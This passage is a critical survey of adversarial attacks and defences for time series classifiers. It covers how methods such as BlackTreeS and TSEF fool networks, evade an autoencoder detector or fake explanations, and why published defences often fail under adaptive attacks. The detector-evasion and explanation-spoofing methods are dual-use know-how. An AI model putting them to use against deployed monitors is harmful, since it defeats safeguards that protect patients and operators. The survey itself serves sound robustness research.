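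In Han's tests, however, the distilled InceptionTime was 11.4 percentage points more accurate under the Carlini–Wagner attack than under PGD, although both attacks could change each value in a series by the same maximum amount. The Carlini–Wagner attack therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 11.4% of the series, averaged over the datasets. GM and SWAP missed even more. Average Defence's largest lead over adversarial training was only 7.2 percentage points, so a lead under one of these three attacks is weak evidence that Average Defence is more robust.

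The attacks' settings may explain part of the failure. The original Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a suitable value of c for each input, whereas Han used 10⁻⁵ throughout. SWAP's target gap between the two highest scores was only 0.02. A series misclassified so narrowly may be classified correctly again when the defence applies a new random alteration, so SWAP probably makes randomised defences look stronger than they are.

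The distilled ResNet scored 0.460 under PGD and 0.456 under Carlini–Wagner, lower than the undefended ResNet's 0.495 and 0.489. This suggests that distillation's good scores on InceptionTime came from failed attacks rather than real robustness.

### Noise and smoothing against a better attack

In *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested noise and smoothing separately on all 128 UCR datasets, training five kinds of network with each applied to the input. One of their attacks, FFT, adds a penalty to SWAP that discourages low frequencies in the perturbation, leaving mostly high ones. They chose this design because an earlier experiment had suggested that networks rely more on local detail than on the overall shape of a series.

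The table gives the share of attacked series that each network misclassified under the FFT attack. The figure in brackets is the average ℓ2 size of the successful perturbations.

| Network | No alteration | White noise | Gaussian smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionTime | 73.8% (0.740) | 66.7% (1.019) | 69.8% (0.615) |
| LSTM-FCN | 72.9% (0.645) | 64.5% (1.084) | 71.7% (0.514) |
| MACNN | 59.4% (0.489) | 56.4% (0.967) | 48.6% (0.612) |
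| ResNet | 90.8% (0.323) | 76.3% (0.922) | 81.0% (0.601) |
| TS2V | 65.3% (0.855) | 54.2% (1.307) | 52.4% (1.117) |

Noise and smoothing both lowered the attack's success rate on every network, but the attack still misled the networks on about half of the series or more. Noise also forced the attacker to make changes 1.4 to 2.9 times as large, which helps if the attacker has to keep them small. Smoothing did not have this effect consistently, and on two networks the successful changes became smaller.

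Smoothing did not stop an attack made of fast waves, probably because the attack computed its gradient through the smoothing layer and could find changes that passed through it. Penalising slow waves barely changed the success rate against the smoothed InceptionTime, which was 69.8% of the series for FFT and 69.3% for SWAP. The penalty mainly helped the attacker by making the perturbation smaller.

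The choice of attack mattered about as much as the defence. Averaged over the five networks, adding noise reduced PGD's success rate from 63.5% to 51.2%, but FFT succeeded on 63.6% of the series with noise added, so testing with PGD alone would have made the noise defence look more effective than it was.

### Filters that repair the series

Purification means repairing an attacked input before it reaches the classifier. In *On the Effects of Filtering Methods on Adversarial Timeseries Data*, Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar (2023) applied four simple filters to clean and attacked series from five datasets to test whether such filters could work as a defence.

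A filter has to separate the perturbation from the signal. This is easier for a smooth light spectrum than for engine noise, where neighbouring measurements already differ a lot. Abdu-Aguye's 2025 thesis cites this lack of local smoothness as the reason for repairing the network's internal features instead of the series. Its method, FeMPure, adds a small wavelet-based network that corrects features distorted by an attack. The thesis reports that FeMPure outperformed adversarial training and several other defences, including in tests where the attacker knew about the defence. Those tests are stronger evidence than standard attacks alone, but their strength depends on how well the attacks were adapted to FeMPure.

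Other purifiers learn what clean data look like. *WearGuard* uses an autoencoder to rebuild signals from wearable motion sensors. *INTARG* (2026) cites a method for power-system events that uses a diffusion model, which removes noise step by step. Such models can adapt to complicated signals better than a fixed filter can, but they must be trained and can take many steps per input, so they save less computation compared with adversarial training.

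### Random convolutions as a defence

Instead of altering the series, developers can replace the trained layers of the network with random ones. *ROCKET* (2019) introduced a classifier that does this and matches the best methods on the UCR archive at a fraction of the computing cost. As *Bake off redux* (2023) explains, it works in three steps:

1. Create thousands of short filters of 7, 9 or 11 points with random weights.
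2. Slide each filter along the series, and record its largest output and the share of its outputs that are positive.
3. Train a linear classifier on these numbers, two for each filter.

*Investigating strategies towards adversarially robust time series classification* (2022) tested classifiers with fixed filters against two attacks on 85 datasets and concluded that the classifiers are robust. Dong and colleagues say these classifiers use ROCKET features. The result would mean much less if the attacked series had been made to fool a neural network rather than the classifiers being tested. This is possible, because the 2019 study by Ismail Fawaz and colleagues also covered 85 datasets and two attacks, and later researchers reused its attacked series.

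Gradient attacks can also miss ROCKET's weaknesses, because the share of positive outputs changes only when an output crosses zero, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An adaptive attacker could replace this step with a smooth curve when computing the gradient, or train a neural network to imitate the classifier. When Karim and colleagues used an imitating network to attack their DTW classifier, they found fewer adversarial examples than against an FCN, and the changes had to be larger.

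The 2022 paper makes the same claim of robustness for classifying by Euclidean distance, and part of this claim has a simple proof. Suppose that a series is at distance d₁ from its nearest neighbour in the correct class and d₂ from its nearest neighbour in any other class. If an attacker moves it by an ℓ2 distance s, the first distance becomes at most d₁ + s and the second at least d₂ − s. The label therefore cannot change while

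s < (d₂ − d₁) / 2

For a series of 166 points and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, this guarantee requires a gap of about 2.6 between d₂ and d₁. The guarantee covers series that clearly belong to one class, but not those near a class boundary.

### Distorting the scores an attacker sees

Some black-box attackers try small changes and keep those that make the classifier less confident. In *Score-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Using Simulated Annealing Classification*, Liu and Luo (2024) defend against these attacks by changing the confidence scores the system reports. The classifier and its predicted labels stay the same, so clean accuracy does not fall.

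The method uses the margin between the probabilities of the top two labels. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of length 0.05 and mirrors the margin within its interval:

reported margin = 2 × midpoint of the interval − true margin

For example, a true margin of 0.62 lies between 0.60 and 0.65, so the system reports 0.63. If the attacker lowers the true margin to 0.61, the reported margin rises to 0.64, and the attacker will probably discard the change. Margins that are far apart keep their order, so the scores remain roughly useful to honest users. The attacker can still make progress with a change large enough to move the true margin into a lower interval.

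Liu and Luo tested this on InceptionTime with their own attack, which replaces stretches of the perturbation with random values of +ε or −ε. Multiplying their attack success rates by the share of attacks that the defence failed to stop gives the success rates that remain:

| Dataset | ε = 0.05, before and after | ε = 0.1, before and after | ε = 0.15, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| UWaveGestureLibraryAll | 59%, 12% | 95%, 49% | 100%, 76% |
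| OSULeaf | 40%, 4% | 83%, 19% | 93%, 39% |
| ECG5000 | 34%, 5% | 38%, 11% | 51%, 19% |
| ChlorineConcentration | 98%, 29% | 99%, 59% | 100%, 74% |

The paper's headline result of protection against up to 91.24% of attacks comes from OSULeaf at the smallest budget. At larger budgets, the first few random perturbations often change the label before the reported scores can mislead the attacker. On two datasets at ε = 0.15, more than half of the successful attacks needed four queries or fewer.

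This defence cannot replace adversarial training, because it does not make the network itself more robust. It does nothing against an attacker who has the gradients, transfers a perturbation from another network or uses only the predicted labels. An attacker who knows the interval length can also undo the distortion by applying the same formula again, which turns the reported 0.63 back into 0.62. The length is hard to keep secret, because the reported margin jumps by twice that length whenever the true margin crosses from one interval to the next.

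## Why do defences become outdated?

A defence can become outdated in two ways. A better attack may fool the classifier with changes no larger than the defence was supposed to withstand, which means the original claim was wrong. Or the claim may still hold, but attackers have turned to changes it never covered. Researchers have documented many failures of the first kind for images, and several newer attacks on time series cause the second kind.

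### Why attackers have the advantage

A defence must withstand every change that the threat model allows, so a single successful attack is enough to refute it. Athalye and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry between attacker and defender. Measured robust accuracy is also only an upper bound, so later attacks on the same model with the same budget can only lower the figure in the original paper, unless a mistake in the test made it too low.

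A classifier inside a monitor may also run unchanged for years, which gives an attacker time to find out how its defence works before choosing a method. Inventors have to test a defence before anyone else has had a reason to attack it, and they usually pick well-known attacks. Abdu-Aguye and colleagues, for example, tested their 2020 detector against FGSM and BIM, which date from 2014 and 2016 and so could not have been designed to avoid the irregularities that the detector measures.

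Protection against one kind of change often fails to carry over to another. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited robustness under other norms. Belkhouja and colleagues found a similar gap within their DTW attack, in which the weight α₂ rewards Euclidean distance from the original. Networks needed training examples both with α₂ = 0 and with α₂ above zero to be well protected. Those trained only on the first kind could not resist all the DTW examples. Those trained only on the second did worst, which Belkhouja and colleagues attribute to a lack of training examples close to the original in Euclidean distance.

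In their 2024 work on randomized smoothing, Dong and colleagues argue that new attacks keep making time series defences out of date, and give this as a reason to study certificates. If a certificate is correct, no later attack can succeed within the certified radius. However, an ℓ2 certificate gives no protection against a shift in time that moves the series further than that radius.

### The record on images

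Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, that were claimed but not proven to resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The team's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, while staying within the budget and access that each paper allowed the attacker.

| Defence | What misled gradient attacks | Accuracy under attack |
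|---|---|---|
| Rewriting pixels as on–off codes | No usable gradient | 0% |
| Detecting unusual values inside the network | Misleading gradient | 5% |
| Compressing, cropping or rebuilding the image | No usable gradient | 0% |
| Switching off random parts of the network | Randomness | 0% |
| Resizing and padding the image at random | Randomness | 0% |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | Long chain of computation | 9% |
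| Replacing the image with a generated one | Long chain of computation | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | Nothing | 47% |
| Training partly on attacks against an earlier network | Nothing | 15% |

The table's rows cover different image collections and budgets, so small differences between them mean little. Where a defence was originally combined with adversarial training, the table gives the result for the defence alone. The 55% comes from classifying handwritten digits, an easy task. Athalye and colleagues found that the principle behind that defence gives no protection, and that the attack fell short only because the generative model was imperfect.

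Later defences for time series reused several of these ideas, including random alterations, cleaning with a generative model, and detection. The method in the third row, from *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, relied partly on random alterations.

After 2018, more inventors tried to attack their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke thirteen defences whose papers had already attempted adaptive attacks. The papers' own attacks were typically incomplete and left the defence's real weakness untested. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen as instructive examples, so the result does not show what share of all defences would fail.

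AutoAttack partly automates such tests and prevents failures caused by badly chosen settings. However, its fixed set of attacks is not designed for new detectors or new ways of altering the input, so someone still has to work out how to attack them.

### Changes that norms do not describe

Most defences for time series assume that the attacker will keep each measurement, or the whole series, within a fixed distance of the original. Belkhouja and Doppa dropped this assumption in an attack called TSA-STAT. It limits the change in summary statistics instead:

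|Sᵢ(x′) − Sᵢ(x)| ≤ εᵢ for each statistic Sᵢ

The statistics are the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square, and either the skewness or the kurtosis, which describe the shape of the distribution. The root mean square adds little, because the mean and standard deviation already determine it. For series with several channels, the limit applies to each channel.

The attack multiplies powers of the series by adjustable coefficients:

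x′ = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x²

Each time point has its own coefficients. The attacker uses gradient descent to choose coefficients that make the network output the attacker's chosen label while keeping the statistics close to their original values. The attacker can also find one set of coefficients that works for many series and apply it to new ones without using the network again.

Belkhouja and Doppa present a theorem that polynomials allow more adversarial examples than additive perturbations do. This cannot be right for a single series, because the difference between any two series of equal length is an additive perturbation. The claim makes more sense for an attack that must work on many series, because a polynomial can change each one differently, while a fixed perturbation changes them all by the same amount.

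On two human-activity datasets, TSA-STAT produced the attacker's chosen label at least 70% of the time in most tests, including tests on networks trained against FGSM, PGD or Carlini–Wagner. It was less successful on ChlorineConcentration and SyntheticControl. Belkhouja and Doppa computed the attacks on an undefended network and then tested them on the others, so attacks computed directly on the trained networks could succeed more often. TSA-STAT's success rate against LSTMs ranged from 5.7% on a handwriting dataset to 89% on CBF.

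These results show that adversarial training within a norm bound doesn't protect against every attack, but they don't show that every attacked series kept its true label. Shuffling the measurements of a heartbeat in time leaves the statistics unchanged, but the result is no longer a heartbeat. The main evidence that the series kept their labels is a two-dimensional plot, which is weaker evidence than labels from an expert. In the plot, the attacked series lie near the originals, and in most cases nearer than the series produced by PGD.

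Belkhouja and Doppa also compute a certificate for TSA-STAT by classifying many copies of a series, some with zero-mean Gaussian noise and some with Gaussian noise that has a shifted mean, and comparing the votes. They state that the label will stay the same for any series whose mean differs from the original's by at most δ. On WISDM, one of the activity datasets, about 28% of the test series had a certified δ of at least 1.

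This guarantee cannot hold as stated. In most UCR datasets, every series has a mean of zero, whatever its class, so a certificate for one series would force the classifier to give all of them the same label. Comparing votes under noise could at most guarantee that the majority vote stays the same when the whole series is shifted up or down. The size of δ is also doubtful because, for the same votes, the published formula gives a smaller δ when the noise is larger, whereas the radius in standard randomized smoothing grows in proportion to the noise.

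The DTW attack, DTW-AR, removes a different assumption, that the attacker compares measurements only at the same time point. Belkhouja and colleagues computed DTW-AR examples for undefended networks, and those same networks gave the attacker's chosen label for every series they tried. The attack can also make many different examples from one series, because each random alignment path leads to a different result. On five datasets, 87% to 93% of the examples made from a series were more than 0.1 in ℓ2 distance from all the others. A network that has learned to resist one example may therefore still fail on the rest. DTW-AR also fooled networks trained against a simpler DTW attack that always used the best alignment.

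Two series can have a small DTW distance and still look different. Some DTW paths match one measurement with a long stretch of the other series, and the adversarial examples made with them no longer resembled the original. Belkhouja and colleagues therefore excluded those paths.

### Smaller changes to better-chosen targets

Other attacks keep the usual budget but search it more efficiently. The gradient method, GM, picks a wrong label at random and tries to make the network confident in it. This can take a large change if the network considers that label very unlikely. Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *SWAP*, aim for the second most likely label and try to put it only just ahead. If p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities, the attack's targets are

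p₁′ = 0.48 · (p₁ + p₂)

p₂′ = 0.52 · (p₁ + p₂)

For example, probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 become targets of 0.432, 0.468 and 0.10. The second label now leads the first by 0.036, and the third is unchanged.

The table gives results for an undefended InceptionTime on the UCR archive at a budget of 0.1. The last column is the average ℓ2 size of the successful perturbations.

| Attack | Success rate | Size of change |
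|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 45.2% | 1.98 |
| BIM | 43.5% | 1.13 |
| GM | 44.5% | 1.25 |
| SGM, the smooth version of GM | 32.4% | 0.57 |
| SWAP | 53.4% | 0.77 |
| SWAP with a penalty on size | 52.3% | 0.54 |

SWAP's lead over FGSM is about 8 percentage points, which the paper reports as an 18% increase relative to FGSM's rate. BIM did worse than FGSM even though it takes many steps instead of one, so the older attacks may not have been at full strength.

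In Han's later tests, however, SWAP did slightly less damage than PGD to an undefended InceptionTime, possibly because SWAP's success rate counts every changed prediction, including accidental corrections. SWAP matters to defenders mainly because it shows that a perturbation can be much smaller than FGSM's and still work, so a detector that looks for large or jagged changes may miss it.

Wang, Du and colleagues, in *TSFool*, a 2024 paper on recurrent networks, argue that attackers should also choose which series to alter. They start from series that the network already misclassifies although they look typical of their true class:

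1. Build a simple model that imitates the recurrent network but groups series by their visible measurements.
2. Find a series that the simple model labels correctly and the network labels wrongly.
3. Find the nearest series of the same class that the network labels correctly.
4. Move this second series towards the first until it is just short of the point where the label changes.
5. Add a very small amount of noise to push it across.

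Because both series belong to the same class, the result is likely to keep its true label. Wang and colleagues measure this by dividing the attacked series' distance from the centre of its original class by its distance from the centre of the wrong class, after scaling each distance by the typical spread of that class. A ratio below 1 means that the series is still closer to its original class. The average was 0.81 for TSFool, 0.99 for PGD and 1.08 for FGSM, so by this rough measure FGSM often moved series closer to the wrong class.

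TSFool had an average success rate of 87.8% on ten UCR datasets, compared with 76.8% for PGD. The comparison favours TSFool because it attacked series it had selected, while the other attacks were run on every test series. Wang and colleagues report that a version without this selection step still did best. The method needs some misclassified series to start from, so it would work poorly against a network that makes almost no errors.

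A good score for an LSTM tested only with PGD deserves some suspicion, because gradients can shrink or grow sharply over many time steps. Wang and colleagues designed TSFool partly because they consider the gradients of recurrent networks largely unavailable. That overstates the problem, since developers train these networks with gradients, and even FGSM succeeded 72.1% of the time in the same tests.

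### Attackers who see only the outputs

*Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents BlackTreeS, an attack designed to fool a network and evade a detector at the same time. It uses only the network's output scores, estimating the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the scores change.

Many black-box attacks use fewer queries by changing all the measurements at once, but this can give misleading gradient estimates. Suppose the score is x₁ · x₂ and the series is (3, 1), so the true gradient is (1, 3). If the attacker raises the first value and lowers the second by the same small amount, the score falls at a rate of 2. The estimated gradient is then (−2, 2), which has the wrong sign at the first point. Averaging many random tests corrects this, but each test requires more queries.

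BlackTreeS changes one measurement at a time instead. Testing every measurement would take 945 queries per step on the UWave gesture data, which has 315 time points and three channels. The attack therefore tests large stretches first, keeps the most influential ones, divides them and repeats until it has found 20 important points. Changing only a few points also helps the attack avoid detection.

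The detector was an autoencoder that another group had proposed in 2020. It flags series that it reconstructs poorly, and it had caught more than 95% of adversarial examples in some earlier tests. The table gives averages over five networks on UWave. An attack counts as successful only if the network outputs the attacker's chosen label.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Success rate | Detected |
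|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Parameters | 25.9% | 68.6% |
| PGD | Parameters | 41.6% | 59.8% |
| Attack on a substitute network | Outputs | 10.9% | 99.8% |
| AutoZOOM, an earlier black-box attack | Output scores | 52.3% | 91.8% |
| BlackTreeS | Output scores | 57.5% | 14.3% |

If both percentages cover the same attacked series, at least 43% of the BlackTreeS examples succeeded and escaped detection. On two other datasets, the attack's success rates were 70.3% and 93.8%, and the detector caught about a fifth of the examples. The detector had weaknesses even without the new attack, since it caught only 25% of the FGSM examples made against one of the recurrent networks.

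The comparison of success rates is less reliable. PGD has more information than BlackTreeS, so its lower success rate suggests that it was run with poor settings. The stated budget for BlackTreeS also limits the total change, but the published algorithm clearly limits only each step. The detection result is more convincing because Ding and colleagues built the attack around a known weakness of autoencoders, whose reconstruction error barely changes when an attacker alters only a few points.

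Some attacks need only the predicted label. Wang and colleagues tested two of them on recurrent networks. The boundary attack succeeded 79.0% of the time and HopSkipJump, an improved version of it, 83.2%, both more often than PGD. Their perturbations were also much smaller, at 3% to 4% of the data's range compared with 23% for PGD. But the two attacks took 9 to 12 seconds per series, while PGD took 0.13 seconds. Hiding or distorting a system's scores therefore slows an attacker down but does not necessarily stop the attack.

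### Misleading the person who checks

Some systems explain each prediction by marking the time points that influenced it most. A doctor might trust an alarm more if the marked part of a heart trace looks medically relevant. This works as a safeguard only if an attack that changes the label also disturbs the explanation.

*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) shows that an attacker can control both a classifier's label and the explanation for it. The attack, TSEF, looks for short stretches of the series that strongly affect the label and the explanation, then strengthens or weakens certain frequencies within them. Because the rest of the series stays the same, the explanation can remain concentrated in one place. PGD changes nearly every point, which tends to spread the points marked by the explanation across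 the whole series.

On the synthetic dataset LowVar, TSEF produced the attacker's chosen label for 84.8% of the series and PGD for 84.6%. Their success rates were also similar on heart traces, at 95.1% and 94.6%. But on LowVar, the points marked in the explanation were much closer to those the attacker wanted under TSEF, which scored 0.845 compared with PGD's 0.258, where 1 is a match.

The attack could change each point by up to a tenth of the series' full range. For a sine wave with a standard deviation of 1, that is about 0.28, nearly three times the usual limit of 0.1. The attacker also needed full access to both the classifier and the method that produced the explanations. TSEF shows that a plausible explanation does not prove that a prediction is sound, but it gives little evidence of how easily an outsider could fake such an explanation.

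### What has lasted

Adversarial training has held up better than most defences. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the results of Mądry and colleagues, and in 2022 Belkhouja and Doppa still called it the most successful empirical defence. One reason is that it leaves the network's structure unchanged. It adds no rounding, random draw or separate detector that might hide the gradient, so ordinary PGD is already a suitable attack. The claims made for it were also modest. The image network in the 2018 tests kept 47% accuracy under attack, which left less room for a later attack to lower the figure than a claim of 90% would have.

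Adversarial training on ℓp examples has remained effective mainly within its own threat model. TSA-STAT and DTW-AR fooled networks trained this way by using changes that the training was not designed to resist. A hospital worried only about small sensor errors might reasonably keep using such a network, but one worried about altered timing would need another defence.

The strongest attacks may also be hard to carry out in practice. BlackTreeS must query the network repeatedly, and Ding and colleagues note that commercial services often limit queries or charge for them. Without queries, the attacker must rely on examples made for another network. In the tests above, these transferred only 10.9% of the time for Ding and colleagues and 19.5% for Wang and colleagues in *TSFool*. Karim and colleagues had more success with their student network, so limiting queries does not always give this much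 protection. Even so, a defence that fails against an attacker with full access may stop many real attackers.

### Which time series defences have faced an independent test?

A defence is more trustworthy if people other than its inventors have tested it with attacks tailored to its mechanism. Few time series defences have been tested this way.

| Defence | Independent test | Result |
|---|---|---|
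| Adversarial training within a norm | Han's six attacks, plus attacks transferred by Belkhouja and Doppa and Belkhouja and colleagues | Partial protection within the norm, large gaps outside it |
| Autoencoder detector | BlackTreeS, by Ding and colleagues | Caught 14.3% of attacks on UWave |
| Detector using sample entropy and DFA | The trend-adaptive attack by Kim and colleagues | Accuracy of about 0.62, where guessing gives 0.50 |
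| Noise or smoothing before the network | High-frequency attack by Li and colleagues | Attack still misled the networks on about half of the series or more |

The tests of the two detectors were adaptive in that the test designers knew what the detectors measured, but neither attack used the detector's output. Li and colleagues tested noise and smoothing in general, not Han's later combination of six networks.

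Only FeMPure's inventor has tested it against adaptive attacks. Most other defences appear to have had no independent adaptive test. These include RO-TS, training on SGM examples, Han's Average Defence and Shuffle Defence, the recurrence-plot detector, ReLATE+, the autoencoder that checks whether two labels agree, classifiers built on random convolutions, and the distorted confidence scores of Liu and Luo.
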